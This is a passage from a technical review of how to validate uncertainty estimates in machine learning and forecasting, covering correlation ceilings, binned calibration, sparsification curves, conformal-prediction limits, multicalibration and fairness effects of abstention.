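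$$\rho_S = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where d_i is the rank of case i by uncertainty minus its rank by error. Suppose a weather service states uncertainties of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 degrees for five forecasts, which turn out to be off by 0.5, 3, 1, 2 and 9 degrees. The errors rank 1, 4, 2, 3 and 5, so the squared differences add up to 6, and the Spearman correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. The Pearson correlation is 0.74.

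Neither measure tests the scale of the uncertainties. If the service doubled all five figures, both correlations would stay the same. Spearman correlation would also stay the same under any other strictly increasing change to the uncertainties. A few very large errors can dominate Pearson correlation but not Spearman correlation.

### Why an exact estimate scores below 1

Suppose the service's errors follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Their standard deviation σ is 1 degree on settled days and 3 degrees on stormy days, the two kinds of day are equally common, and the service states σ exactly. If we pick a settled day and a stormy day at random, the stormy day's forecast is further off with probability (2/π) arctan 3, or about 80%. In the other 20% or so of pairs, the settled day's forecast is further off, even though both stated uncertainties are correct.

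Pernot (2022), in *Prediction uncertainty validation for computational chemists*, describes the relation between error size and uncertainty as asymmetrical. Large errors should come only from cases with a large uncertainty, but small errors can come from cases with a small or large uncertainty, so we should not expect a strong correlation.

One can calculate the highest possible correlation. Write the error as e = σz, where z is a standard normal variable independent of σ. The average of |z| is √(2/π), the factor of 0.8 from the weather example in the first section. Then

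$$\mathrm{Cov}(\sigma,|e|) = \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\;\mathrm{Var}(\sigma), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(|e|) = E[\sigma^2] - \tfrac{2}{\pi}E[\sigma]^2$$

The squared correlation is the squared covariance divided by both variances:

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\frac{2}{\pi}\,\mathrm{Var}(\sigma)}{E[\sigma^2] - \frac{2}{\pi}E[\sigma]^2}$$

For the weather service, the average of σ is 2, its variance is 1 and the average of σ² is 5. This gives ρ² = 0.26 and a correlation of 0.51, even though the service knows everything anyone could know in advance.

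The meteorologist Houtekamer obtained a general result in 1993 by assuming that the logarithm of σ is itself normally distributed, with standard deviation b. Under that assumption E[σ]² = exp(−b²) × E[σ²]. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by E[σ²] gives

$$\rho^2 = \frac{\frac{2}{\pi}\left(1-e^{-b^2}\right)}{1-\frac{2}{\pi}e^{-b^2}}$$

The ceiling therefore depends only on how much σ varies from case to case. The table gives this ceiling and the one for Spearman correlation at several values of b. The Spearman ceiling comes from numerical integration of the same model.

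| b | Range of σ in about two-thirds of cases, relative to its median | Highest Pearson correlation | Highest Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.90 to 1.11 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| 0.3 | 0.74 to 1.35 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 to 1.65 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| 1.0 | 0.37 to 2.72 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| No limit | No limit | 0.80 | 1 |

When b is 0, σ is the same for every case, so the exact estimate is constant and the ceiling is 0. The estimate's correlation with error is undefined, because the formula divides by the variance of u, which is 0. A nearly constant estimate will have a correlation close to 0. No method could order these forecasts better than chance, because all of them are equally likely to be badly wrong.

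The highest possible Pearson correlation is lower still if large errors are more common than under a normal distribution. For errors that follow a Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, it cannot exceed 0.71 however much σ varies. A noisy estimate of σ also lowers this limit. If b is 0.5 and the service estimates σ from the spread of only five simulations, the limit falls from 0.53 to 0.42. With ten simulations, it falls to 0.47.

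### Ensemble spread in weather forecasting

Weather forecasters ran into this ceiling when they checked whether the spread of their ensembles predicted the error of the average forecast. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, warned that the correlation need not be high even for a perfect ensemble, one that samples every source of error correctly. They expected it to be higher where spread varies more from day to day. In forecasts from the American national weather centre, the strength of the correlation differed between places and was related to how much the spread varied there. They also expected spread to be most useful when it is very large or very small for the location.

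Grimit and Mass report in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty* that b is typically between 0.3 and 0.5 in real ensembles, which implies a maximum correlation of 0.36 to 0.53. They list more than a dozen studies, of forecasts ranging from hurricane tracks to rainfall, in which the correlations generally did not exceed 0.6 to 0.7. A correlation of 0.7 would need a b of about 0.9, or a different measure of spread or error.

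They also simulated 10,000 forecasts from a perfect ensemble of 50 members with b = 0.5. The ensemble's own distribution predicted the size of the error only 6% better than the distribution of past errors on all days. Most of the gain came on days with unusually large or small spread. An operator who checks only the few most uncertain forecasts may therefore benefit more than the overall correlation suggests.

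*Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) proposes reporting the correlation as a fraction of its theoretical limit. If b is 0.5, for example, the limit is 0.53, so an observed correlation of 0.40 is about three-quarters of it. The paper also separates two questions that the correlation alone combines: whether the spread varies enough to justify running an ensemble, and whether the expected error varies with the spread. On temperature forecasts for the western United States and flow forecasts for the Brahmaputra river, statistical correction could make the spread as reliable as a perfect ensemble's. But it also reduced the potential information in the variation of the spread, a loss that the ratio alone doesn't show.

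### Volatility forecasts in finance

Economists faced the same problem when forecasting volatility, the standard deviation of an asset's return. Andersen and Bollerslev (1998), in *Answering the Skeptics*, studied a standard model, GARCH(1,1), which predicts tomorrow's variance from today's variance and squared return. They fitted it to five years of daily exchange rates and forecast the variance for each of the next 260 trading days. The squared Pearson correlation (R²) between the forecasts and the squared returns was 0.047 for the Deutschmark against the dollar and 0.026 for the yen. Similar results elsewhere had led some economists to conclude that such models had little practical value.

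Andersen and Bollerslev calculated that if returns followed the fitted models, R² would be only 0.064 for the mark and 0.096 for the yen. With normally distributed shocks, it could never exceed 1/3. A day's squared return is an unbiased but extremely noisy measure of that day's variance, since prices can end a turbulent day close to where they started.

They measured the outcome better by adding up the squared returns over all 288 five-minute intervals in a day. In simulations of the two fitted models, this raised R² from 0.063 to 0.483 for the mark and from 0.089 to 0.488 for the yen, although the forecasts were the same. On the real exchange rates, daily models also explained about half of the variation in volatility when it was measured this way.

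Few fields can do this, because most inputs have only one outcome. A given place has only one temperature at noon on Tuesday, for example, and nobody can rerun the day to measure the forecast's error again. The alternative is to pool the errors from different cases with similar stated uncertainty.

### Comparing spread with error in bins

To do this, a tester sorts the cases by stated uncertainty and divides them into B bins with equal numbers of cases. For each bin b, the tester computes the root-mean-square error, RMSE_b, and the root of the average stated variance, RMV_b. If the error bars are right, the two agree in every bin. The report will call this property consistency: calibration within each level of stated uncertainty. The expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) averages the relative gaps:

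$$\mathrm{ENCE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{|\mathrm{RMV}_b-\mathrm{RMSE}_b|}{\mathrm{RMV}_b}$$

Suppose the weather service's forecasts fall into two bins. The first has a stated uncertainty of 1 degree and a root-mean-square error of 1.2 degrees, and the second has 3 and 2.4. Both gaps are 20% of the stated uncertainty, so the ENCE is 0.20. Some studies, including *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models*, compare variances instead of their square roots, which gives 0.40 for the same forecasts. In either version, a bin adds less than 1 to the sum if its error bars are too wide but can add any amount if they are too narrow.

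A constant error bar passes this test. If the service stated the overall root-mean-square error for every forecast, the bins would be random samples of all the forecasts, and each bin's error would match the stated figure apart from chance variation. ENCE can therefore be close to zero for an estimate that cannot rank the cases, just as Model A in the clinic had perfect calibration and an AUROC of 0.5. A tester should also check how much the stated error varies between bins.

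A quicker check divides each error by its stated uncertainty and computes the variance of the results, which should be 1. This tests only average calibration. Pernot reanalysed 257 predicted heats of formation (the energy released or absorbed when a compound forms) and found a variance of 1.28, give or take 0.20, which is close enough to 1 to pass. When he split the cases by stated uncertainty, the variance ranged from 0.5 to 3, so some of the stated uncertainties were too large and others too small.

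Checks within bins need a lot of data. According to Pernot, it takes about 200 cases to detect reliably that intervals meant to contain 95% of outcomes contain only 90%, and tests of the variance need similar numbers. Ten bins would therefore need about 2,000 cases. He also advises against binning by uncertainty when the uncertainty comes from an ensemble of fewer than 30 members. Most deep ensembles are smaller than that. With so few members, some cases land in the lowest bin because the members' predictions happened to agree, which makes the bin look overconfident.

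### Sparsification curves and a fairer reference

A sparsification curve is a risk-coverage curve for errors that have a size. The tester removes the most uncertain cases step by step and plots the mean absolute error of the rest, usually divided by that of all the cases. If the weather service with its settled and stormy days removed the more uncertain half of its forecasts, its mean absolute error would fall from 1.6 to 0.8 degrees.

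The usual benchmark is an oracle, which removes the cases with the largest actual errors first. The area between the two curves is the AUSE, the area under the sparsification error. Kristoffersson Lind, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep regression*, supply a formula for it:

$$\mathrm{AUSE} = \int_0^1 \frac{\mathrm{MAE}_u(\alpha)-\mathrm{MAE}_{\mathrm{oracle}}(\alpha)}{\mathrm{MAE}}\,d\alpha$$

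MAE is the mean absolute error over all cases. MAE_u(α) is the MAE after removing the fraction α of cases with the highest uncertainty, and MAE_oracle(α) is the MAE after removing the same fraction with the largest errors. A lower AUSE is better. Misplacing a large error in the uncertainty ranking raises the AUSE more than misplacing a small one, whereas Spearman correlation depends only on the ranks.

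Nobody can match the oracle without knowing the errors, so the lowest achievable AUSE is above zero, just as the highest achievable correlation is below 1. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues computed this minimum for artificial data whose true noise they knew. Even with the true distribution as the uncertainty estimate, the AUSE was 0.59 when the noise was constant and 0.23 when it varied. A tester who doesn't know the minimum can compare two scores for the same predictions but can't tell how good either is.

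Pernot, who calls these plots confidence curves, replaces the oracle with a reference that an exact estimate could reach. For each case, the tester draws an artificial error from a distribution with mean zero and standard deviation equal to the stated uncertainty u_i, then computes the curve for these errors. Repeating this many times gives an average curve and a band that should contain 95% of such curves. If the stated uncertainties are right, the real curve should lie inside the band. The tester must choose the distribution's shape, but according to Pernot this mainly affects the width of the band. The same artificial errors give a ceiling for the correlation without assuming anything about how σ varies.

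Two of his examples show how the references differ. In one, which used 1,000 artificial cases with exact uncertainties, the confidence curve matched the probabilistic reference. The curve fell steadily but stayed far above the oracle, so comparing it only with the oracle might suggest a poor estimate. The Spearman correlation was 0.49.

The other example compares two sets of error bars for predicted reaction rates. Both put the cases in the same order, so their confidence curves were identical, and in both sets the intervals meant to contain 95% of the errors contained 99.5%. But the intervals were up to eight times too wide in one set and at most about twice too wide in the other. Only the probabilistic references, which depend on the stated uncertainties, showed that the second set was much closer to being right. Either set would work for choosing which predictions to check, but a chemist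 who needs to know how far off a single prediction might be should use the second.

The probabilistic reference still can't detect an error in the overall scale of the error bars. Both curves start at 1 because each is divided by its own average, so doubling every error bar changes neither. Pernot therefore requires a separate test of average calibration.

| Test | Tests ranking? | Tests scale? | Result for a constant, correct uncertainty |
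|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson or Spearman correlation | Yes | No | Undefined, or near 0 |
| AUSE | Yes | No | High |
| Variance of error divided by uncertainty | No | On average only | 1 (passes) |
| ENCE | Only if the bins differ | At each level of uncertainty | Near 0 (passes) |
| Confidence curve with probabilistic reference | Yes | Relative sizes only | Flat (passes) |

### Is Spearman correlation unsuitable?

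Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues call Spearman correlation "in general unsuitable" for judging uncertainty estimates, because it was unstable on small test sets and converged to zero as the test set grew. They recommend the AUSE instead. Their evidence comes from four artificial data sets and a task in which a network estimates depth from pairs of photographs.

The correlation should converge to zero on one of the artificial sets, where the noise has the same size everywhere. On the set with varying noise, the standard deviation is 0.4 × |cos(1.5πx)| for inputs x spread evenly between −1 and 1, so it ranges from 0 to 0.4. The Spearman correlation between the noise's true size and the absolute error then works out at about 0.5, and a larger test set brings the measured value closer to 0.5 rather than zero. But Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues report 0.028 for the true distribution on 1,000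 cases.

They attribute the low value to inputs near x = 0, which have similar uncertainties but very different errors. That is a good reason for a correlation of 0.5 instead of 1, but it applies equally to small and large test sets.

Their own AUSE results suggest that something went wrong in calculating the Spearman correlations. On the data with varying noise, the AUSE was 0.23, whereas a score unrelated to error would have had about 0.67. The conflict is clearest on a third data set, where each outcome lies near one of two curves, 0.5 + cos(2πx) or 0.5 − cos(2πx). An ensemble of networks predicted the midpoint between the curves, so its error and its stated uncertainty were both close to |cos(2πx)|. Its AUSE of 0.007 was almost perfect, so the order by uncertainty nearly matched the order by error. The Spearman correlation should have been close to 1, but the reported value is −0.042.

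The cause may be a common programming mistake, correlating the positions returned by a sorting function instead of the ranks. This is a guess, but it would explain why the correlation looks unstable on small test sets and settles at zero on large ones. The correlation between two unrelated lists has a standard error of about 0.38 for 8 cases and 0.004 for 65,536, the smallest and largest test sets in the stability experiment.

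The results on photographs are harder to judge because the Spearman correlations were also near zero, while the AUSE was between 0.10 and 0.16. Both results could occur together if the uncertainty picked out a few very large errors and ordered the rest at random. An operator who mainly wants to catch large errors would then have good reason to prefer the AUSE. But the claim that Spearman correlation approaches zero on large test sets holds only if the expected error is the same for every input, or if the uncertainty has no relation to the error.

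### Correlation in recent work on atomistic models

Researchers who build interatomic potentials, models that predict the energy of a group of atoms and the forces on them, still rely on Spearman correlation. They often use uncertainty to choose which configurations of atoms to send for a computationally demanding quantum-mechanical calculation, then add the results to the training data. This process, called active learning, depends on ranking, as a review queue does. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus deep ensembles for uncertainty quantification* (2025) reports the Spearman correlation between stated standard deviation and absolute error for this purpose, alongside separate measures of calibration.

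*Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* measures ranking mainly by the AUSE and also by Spearman correlation. The correlations of 0.26 to 0.45 given earlier for this study come from a test set of 5,000 configurations, so they had not collapsed to zero. The study also tracked ranking and calibration during training. While a model pretrained on less accurate calculations was learning from more accurate ones, its ranking by total uncertainty recovered on familiar test data, but its error bars became steadily worse calibrated. This is probably because the variance output was fitted to the training errors, which kept shrinking, while the errors on new configurations did not.

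The team chose 500 of 2,500 new configurations for accurate calculation, then retrained the models. Choosing by uncertainty instead of at random made them more accurate, by 2.3 to 2.5 millielectronvolts per atom for pretrained models and 0.8 to 1.6 for the others. This is more direct evidence than any correlation that the uncertainties rank configurations usefully.

Results from Ho and colleagues show that a change in correlation can be informative even when the highest achievable correlation is unknown. On simulations of lithium chloride, the original uncertainty had a Spearman correlation of 0.386 with the force error. Standard conformal prediction left this unchanged because it multiplies every uncertainty by the same factor. Separate multipliers for four classes of atom raised the correlation to 0.420, and the multipliers learned by the small network raised it to 0.589. The predictions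 and their errors were the same throughout, so the original score must have lacked some information about which forces were likely to be wrong.

Comparisons between different models or data sets are harder to interpret. *Model Accuracy and Data Heterogeneity Shape Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) found that the correlation for an ensemble of six models rose as the models became more accurate, and was higher on test data than on training data. The uncertainty estimates may have been better in those cases, but the test data also differed from the training data, so the expected errors may have varied more, which would raise the ceiling on the correlation. The correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 that Busch and colleagues found for language models on molecules are ambiguous in the same way. They would be close to the best possible if b were about 0.3 to 0.5, as in weather forecasting, but far from it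 if b were 1.

Mehdi, Cho and Isayev (2026), in *Knowing when to trust machine-learned interatomic potentials*, argue that disagreement between ensemble members correlates only weakly with the error on each molecule. They propose PROBE, a small classifier that takes a trained model's internal representation of each atom and outputs the probability that the prediction is reliable. They describe this as a move from predicting the size of the error to deciding which predictions to accept.

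An operator whose uncertainties are well calibrated can do the same without a new model, by setting a largest acceptable error. If the weather service tolerates errors of up to 3 degrees, a forecast with a σ of 1 has a 0.3% chance of exceeding the limit, and one with a σ of 3 has a 32% chance. Each forecast is then either acceptable or not, so the tester can use the AUROC and the risk-coverage curve. A forecast 3.1 degrees off counts as much as one 10 degrees off, so this works best when the harm from an error depends mainly on whether it exceeds the limit.

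## Does the link hold for every group and on unfamiliar data?

An uncertainty estimate can pass the tests described so far and still be wrong for a whole group of cases. Suppose a weather service gives every temperature forecast as "plus or minus 3 degrees" and intends 90% of these intervals to contain the true temperature. Four-fifths of the forecasts are for lowland stations, where 95% of the intervals contain it, and the rest are for mountain stations, where only 70% do. The overall rate is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.90, which matches the target, so checking it would not reveal the problem. Out of 1,000 forecasts, 100 miss, and 60 of those are among the 200 mountain forecasts.

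### Four levels of calibration

Average calibration covers all cases together. Consistency requires calibration within each level of stated uncertainty, and adaptivity requires it within each region of the input features, such as the mountains. The strictest requirement is that the estimate be correct for every single input. Pernot (2023), in *Calibration in Machine Learning Uncertainty Quantification*, writes the first three as conditions on Z, a case's error divided by its stated uncertainty u:

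$$\langle Z^2\rangle = 1, \qquad \langle Z^2 \mid u=\sigma\rangle = 1 \;\text{ for every } \sigma, \qquad \langle Z^2 \mid X=x\rangle = 1 \;\text{ for every } x$$

The angle brackets stand for an average, and X is a feature of the input. Consistency and adaptivity each imply average calibration, but neither implies the other unless u always rises or always falls as X increases. The weather service's constant error bars are consistent but not adaptive.

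If X were the entire input instead of one feature, an adaptive estimate would be correct for every input. It would also be consistent, because the input determines u, and it would put cases in the best possible order for review, because it would match each case's expected error. Consistency alone guarantees much less. For example, the service's mountain forecasts miss six times as often as lowland forecasts with the same error bar.

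### Tests for adaptivity

To test adaptivity, Pernot sorts the cases by a feature and divides them into bins of equal size. For each bin he computes the mean of Z² and estimates a 95% confidence interval for that mean by resampling the bin's cases many times. If the error bars are right everywhere, about 95% of the confidence intervals should contain 1. Sorting by u instead tests consistency. For prediction intervals, the tester counts how many in each bin contain the true value.

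Pernot applied this to 13,885 predicted atomisation energies (the energy needed to split a molecule into separate atoms) from QM9, a standard set of small molecules. The model's developers had already recalibrated its uncertainties. The mean of Z² over all molecules was 0.96, so the uncertainties were well calibrated on average. When he sorted the molecules by stated uncertainty, 86 of 100 bins passed. Only 60 passed when he sorted by molecular mass, and 62 when he sorted by the fraction of heteroatoms (atoms other than carbon and hydrogen).

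The 86 is probably better than it looks, because even perfect error bars might pass in only about 90 bins. Each bin held about 139 molecules, and Pernot notes that with bins of 100 or more, his 95% confidence intervals may contain the right value only 90% of the time. The results for mass and heteroatoms are too low to be explained this way. For molecules lighter than 120 daltons, the mean of Z² was around 0.5, so the error bars were about 1.4 times too wide, while those for the heaviest were slightly too narrow. A chemist who used them to decide which predictions to check would check too many light molecules and too few heavy ones.

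Uncertainty estimates that pass the test for one feature may still fail it for features that nobody tried. Images and molecular structures have no obvious feature to sort by, so the tester has to use a summary, such as mass, or an algorithm that groups similar inputs. Pernot also considered random groups, but they seldom coincide with the region where calibration fails. He recommends the count of passing bins mainly for sets of more than 10,000 cases.

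*Validation of uncertainty quantification metrics* (2023), a longer guide by Pernot, uses artificial data with known noise to show what simpler checks miss. He took 5,000 cases with correct error bars and shuffled the error bars among the cases. The variance of the errors was still 0.98 times the average stated variance, so comparing the two did not reveal the shuffling. The variance of Z, which is each error divided by its own error bar, rose to 53.8.

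### Good averages that hide local failures

The same thing happens with classifiers. Kelly and Smyth, in *Variable-Based Calibration for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), compare a model's accuracy at each value v of a feature with its average confidence there:

$$\mathrm{VCE}(v) = \left|\,P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid v) - \mathbb{E}[\hat{P} \mid v]\,\right|$$

Variable-based calibration error is the average gap, over all cases, between a model's confidence and its accuracy at each value of a variable such as age. After a network trained to detect heart disease from patient records was recalibrated with Platt scaling, its expected calibration error on 15,000 test patients was 0.74%, but its variable-based calibration error for age was 2.04%. The network was underconfident by five percentage points or more for younger patients and overconfident for older ones.

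The gap was much wider for a network that used 1994 American census data to predict whether a person earned over $50,000 a year. Before recalibration, the network was overconfident at every age, and its expected calibration error and its calibration error by age were both 20.67%. The best standard recalibration method reduced the expected calibration error to 1.65%, but the error by age was still 9.59%. The network's predicted chance of error was nearly the same at all ages, while its true error rate was highest around age 50. Kelly and Smyth then used a decision tree to divide people by age and recalibrated each group separately, which lowered the error by age to 2.11% without raising the overall error.

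In theory, a two-label classifier can have an expected calibration error of zero and a variable-based calibration error of 25%. For example, it might be 75% confident in every label, but always right for one half of the inputs and right half the time for the other. The census network was the most extreme of the four cases that Kelly and Smyth examined after recalibration. A language model that judged whether restaurant and shop reviews were positive had a calibration error by review length of only 0.37%, lower than its overall calibration error of 1.73%. A low variable-based error can also be misleading, because overconfident and underconfident predictions for people of the same age can cancel out in the average.

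These checks require someone to suspect the right feature. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) presents a method that automatically searches for regions of inputs where the model is miscalibrated. Each case has a residual, which is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the model's predicted probability of a 1. A small network maps each input to a point in an abstract space, and the average residual of nearby points estimates the local miscalibration. The model is overconfident where this average is negative and underconfident where it is positive.

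They train this network to make the local averages as large as possible, whether positive or negative, because overconfident and underconfident cases might otherwise be placed together and cancel out. The network could inflate the averages by placing every example far from all the others, so that each average was just one noisy residual. The training therefore penalises isolated points.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar applied the method to 12 language models on four benchmarks, covering medical and general exam questions and people's preferences between two answers. For each of the 48 pairings of model and benchmark, they measured the calibration error separately for the test cases that the method marked as overconfident and those it marked as underconfident, and took the larger error. In 18 pairings, this error exceeded the error over all cases by at least 0.06. In those 18, the set with the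 larger error held 41% of the test cases on average.

Isotonic regression and temperature scaling improved calibration overall but often made it worse for cases that were already well calibrated. A correction based on the local averages reduced the error in both kinds of miscalibrated region without this side effect. All 12 models were base models, not yet trained to be assistants, so the study gives little indication of how often current assistants have the problem or whether it affects long written answers. The study also picked the worse of two sets using the test data, which makes the gaps look somewhat larger than they are.

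### Why nobody can guarantee every single input

One might hope to remove such failures by demanding correct coverage for every input. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, motivate this with a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. Her intervals could contain the true value for 95% of patients overall and for none under 25. To rule this out, the interval C(x) would have to satisfy

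$$P\left(Y \in C(X) \mid X=x\right) \ge 1-\alpha \quad \text{for every distribution of the data and almost every } x$$

No useful method can guarantee a coverage rate of 1 − α for every individual input without assumptions about the data's distribution. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves this by adapting a lemma from *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012). If the outcome is a number, the prediction set would have infinite length with probability at least 1 − α. If the outcome is a label, each possible label would be in the set with at least that probability. A 90% guarantee for ten grades of disease would therefore produce sets containing at least nine grades on average.

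The reason is that a finite sample carries no information about regions from which it has no cases. Suppose a method trained on 1,000 cases from one population gives a finite interval for some input x. Suppose a second population differs only in a tiny region around x, which accounts for one case in a million and where the outcomes lie far outside that interval. There is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 training cases comes from this region, so the training data will almost always look the same for both populations, and the method will give the same interval, which is wrong for the second. The guarantee must hold for both, so the interval would have to include the distant outcomes. Since they could be any distance away, no finite interval is long enough.

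This argument makes no assumption about how outcomes relate to inputs, and it applies only to inputs that have no chance of recurring exactly. If the doctor recorded only sex and age in whole years, she could calibrate each interval on earlier patients with the same values. If she could assume that similar patients respond similarly, coverage could approach the target for every patient as her data grew. The theorem therefore shows that nobody can guarantee estimates for single inputs without such assumptions, not that the estimates are wrong.

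Users of conformal prediction sometimes overlook this limit. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (Hullman, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites applied papers that describe the method's average guarantee as a "personalized" or "individualized" measure of uncertainty.

Barber and colleagues also tried a weaker requirement of 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to meet it is to widen the intervals until they cover 99.5% of all cases. The misses then make up at most 0.5% of the population, so even if they all fell in the same tenth, the miss rate there would be at most 5%. For normally distributed errors, this makes every interval about 43% longer than an ordinary 95% interval. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do essentially better, because "every subgroup" includes arbitrary collections of dissimilar patients. *Conditional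 predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for estimating the average or median outcome at a given input.

### Guarantees for chosen groups

Coverage can be guaranteed for groups named in advance. Vovk gives the example of a predictor with a stated error rate of 5% that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women. He proposes calibrating each group separately, using only that group's calibration cases. If the weather service did this, its mountain intervals would become longer and its lowland intervals shorter, so that each group had 90% coverage. The service could then also use interval length to decide which forecasts to check first.

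Coverage is less predictable for groups with few calibration cases. A group's actual coverage varies between calibration sets, with a standard deviation of about three percentage points for 99 cases and about one point for 999. With fewer than nine cases, a 90% interval has to be infinite.

Barber and colleagues extended the idea to groups of similar patients, such as everyone within a certain distance of a given patient. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes a more general condition, in which one chooses a weight h(x) for each input and requires that

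$$\mathbb{E}\left[h(X)\left(\mathbf{1}\{Y \in C(X)\} - (1-\alpha)\right)\right] = 0$$

The bracket is positive when the interval contains the outcome and negative when it does not. If h is 1 for mountain stations and 0 elsewhere, the condition requires exact coverage across the mountain stations. Weights that change gradually, for instance with altitude, avoid a sharp boundary between groups.

### Multicalibration

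Calibrating each group separately is awkward when groups overlap, because a scan can be both blurred and from an older patient. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson et al., 2017) addresses this for predicted probabilities. A predictor is multicalibrated if its probabilities match the observed frequencies, within a chosen tolerance, at every level of prediction in every group on a list. The groups may overlap.

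The basic procedure repeats a single update. It looks for a group and a prediction level at which the average outcome differs from the average prediction by more than the tolerance. It then adds the difference to every prediction in that set:

$$p(x) \leftarrow p(x) + \Delta, \qquad \Delta = \text{average outcome} - \text{average prediction}$$

Correcting the predictions for one set of cases may worsen calibration in another set that overlaps with it, so the search continues until every set passes. The search must end, because correcting a set that holds a share w of the cases by Δ lowers the Brier score by w × Δ², and the score cannot fall below zero.

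For the clinic's Model A, the procedure replaces the constant 10% error estimate with 5% for sharp scans and 30% for blurred ones, as separate recalibration did earlier. If 200 of the 1,000 scans are blurred, the Brier score falls from 0.090 to 0.080, and a specialist who reviews the 200 most doubtful scans catches 60 errors instead of 20. If the model mislabels 8% of sharp scans from older patients and 2% of those from younger ones, and the tolerance is 0.02, two more updates give these groups separate estimates too.

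Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated predictor exists for any collection of large groups, and that it only needs to be slightly more complex than the descriptions of the groups. But the procedure needs a lot of data. Twenty groups and ten prediction levels make 200 combinations, and each needs enough cases to distinguish a real calibration error from chance. Hullman and colleagues consider the data requirements impractical for common problems with even a moderately large number of labels.

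### Abstention and gaps between groups

Passing a model's most uncertain cases to people can lower the average error rate on the remaining cases while raising it for one group. Suppose a model is wrong on 40 of 800 cases from a majority group and 60 of 200 from a minority group. The system passes 100 majority cases to people, including 35 errors, and 80 minority cases, including only 10 errors. The overall error rate falls from 10% on all cases to 6.7% on the remaining ones, and the majority's falls from 5% to 0.7%. But the minority's rises from 30% to 42%, because 50 errors remain among 120 cases.

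This happens when the model is more confident in its wrong answers about the minority than in its right ones. For instance, it may rely on a cue that works for most people but misleads it for some. Jones and colleagues reported in 2021 that selective classification can widen existing accuracy gaps between groups and even lower accuracy for some of them. In the example, reviewers who corrected every case they received would still reduce the final error rate for both groups, from 30% to 25% for the minority and from 5% to 0.6% for the majority.

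Even when the uncertainty is genuine, review may burden some groups more than others. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem under British law, using hypothetical applications in consumer credit and reoffending risk. Lenders often have less complete records for groups they have historically excluded, so a model's predictions for those applicants may be more uncertain. If the lender withholds uncertain predictions from its staff, these applicants go to manual review more often and may wait longer for a decision.

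Poor calibration within a group adds to the problem. Suppose the lender reviews every application whose prediction has an entropy of at least 0.9 bits, which means a predicted chance of repayment between about 32% and 68%. Two applicants each have a 75% chance of repaying. If the model predicts 75% for one and 65% for the other because it is underconfident about her group, only the second goes to review. If the model is overconfident about a group, too few of the model's errors on that group reach a person.

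Sargeant and colleagues argue that such a threshold could amount to indirect discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, unless it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A court would ask whether the lender could have used a less harmful alternative, such as recalibration, separate thresholds for each group, or a warning flag beside the prediction. They prefer the flag on legal grounds because it keeps everyone in the same process, but they are unsure how it would affect the quality of decisions. Their paper makes a legal argument and reports no new experiments.

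### When the data change

Uncertainty estimates calibrated on one set of cases stay calibrated on another only if the two sets are similar. Hullman and colleagues note, for example, that the guarantee of conformal prediction can fail when the inputs, the frequencies of the outcomes or the relation between inputs and outcomes shift over time. Different changes damage calibration and ranking in different ways.

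A change in the mix of inputs mainly harms estimates that are not adaptive. The weather service's fixed intervals have 70% coverage for mountain forecasts and 95% for the rest. If the share of mountain forecasts rises from 20% to 60%, overall coverage falls from 90% to 0.4 × 0.95 + 0.6 × 0.70 = 80%. Intervals calibrated separately for each group would keep 90% coverage in both groups, and therefore overall.

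When the relation between inputs and errors changes, uncertainty estimates can lose their calibration but still rank cases correctly. Suppose the clinic starts to see a population in which the model mislabels 10% of sharp scans and 40% of blurred ones. The old estimates of 5% and 30% are now too low, so a threshold based on costs would send too few scans to review. But the model still mislabels blurred scans more often than sharp ones, so a review queue of fixed length would contain the same cases as before.

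The ranking fails when the model assigns low uncertainty to its errors on unfamiliar data. If a new camera produces sharp scans in unfamiliar colours, the model might mislabel 40 out of 100 of them while estimating a 2% chance of error for each. These scans would go to the bottom of the review queue, below scans that the model usually labels correctly. Recalibrating on old scans cannot prevent this, because none of them came from the new camera.

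*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia et al., 2019) compared many methods on shifted data. Recalibration after training fell short, while some methods that average over several models did surprisingly well. The cancer drug study described earlier fits this pattern, since an ensemble responded to shifted data but single networks of the same kind did not. An operator therefore needs to test calibration and ranking separately on cases from the new setting.

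### Confident errors on familiar data

Models also make confident errors on data like their training data. In *FALCON-Discover*, Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026) studied wrong predictions made with at least 90% confidence on seven public tabular data sets. They argue that such errors often cluster in small regions of the data, so a reviewer could find many of them by checking a few cases.

The new method combines the model's confidence with three other signals: how close the input is to the training data, whether its nearest training examples share a label, and how much the prediction changes when the input is blended with its neighbours. A simple weighted rule, fitted on separate cases, ranks the predictions. On the census data, there were 117 confident errors on average. Reviewing the top fifth of predictions found 84 of them, compared with about 11 for the strongest existing method. On two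 other data sets, the number found rose from 21 to 73 of 99 and from 84 to about 180 of 269. On two of the seven data sets, however, the new method found fewer confident errors than the existing one.

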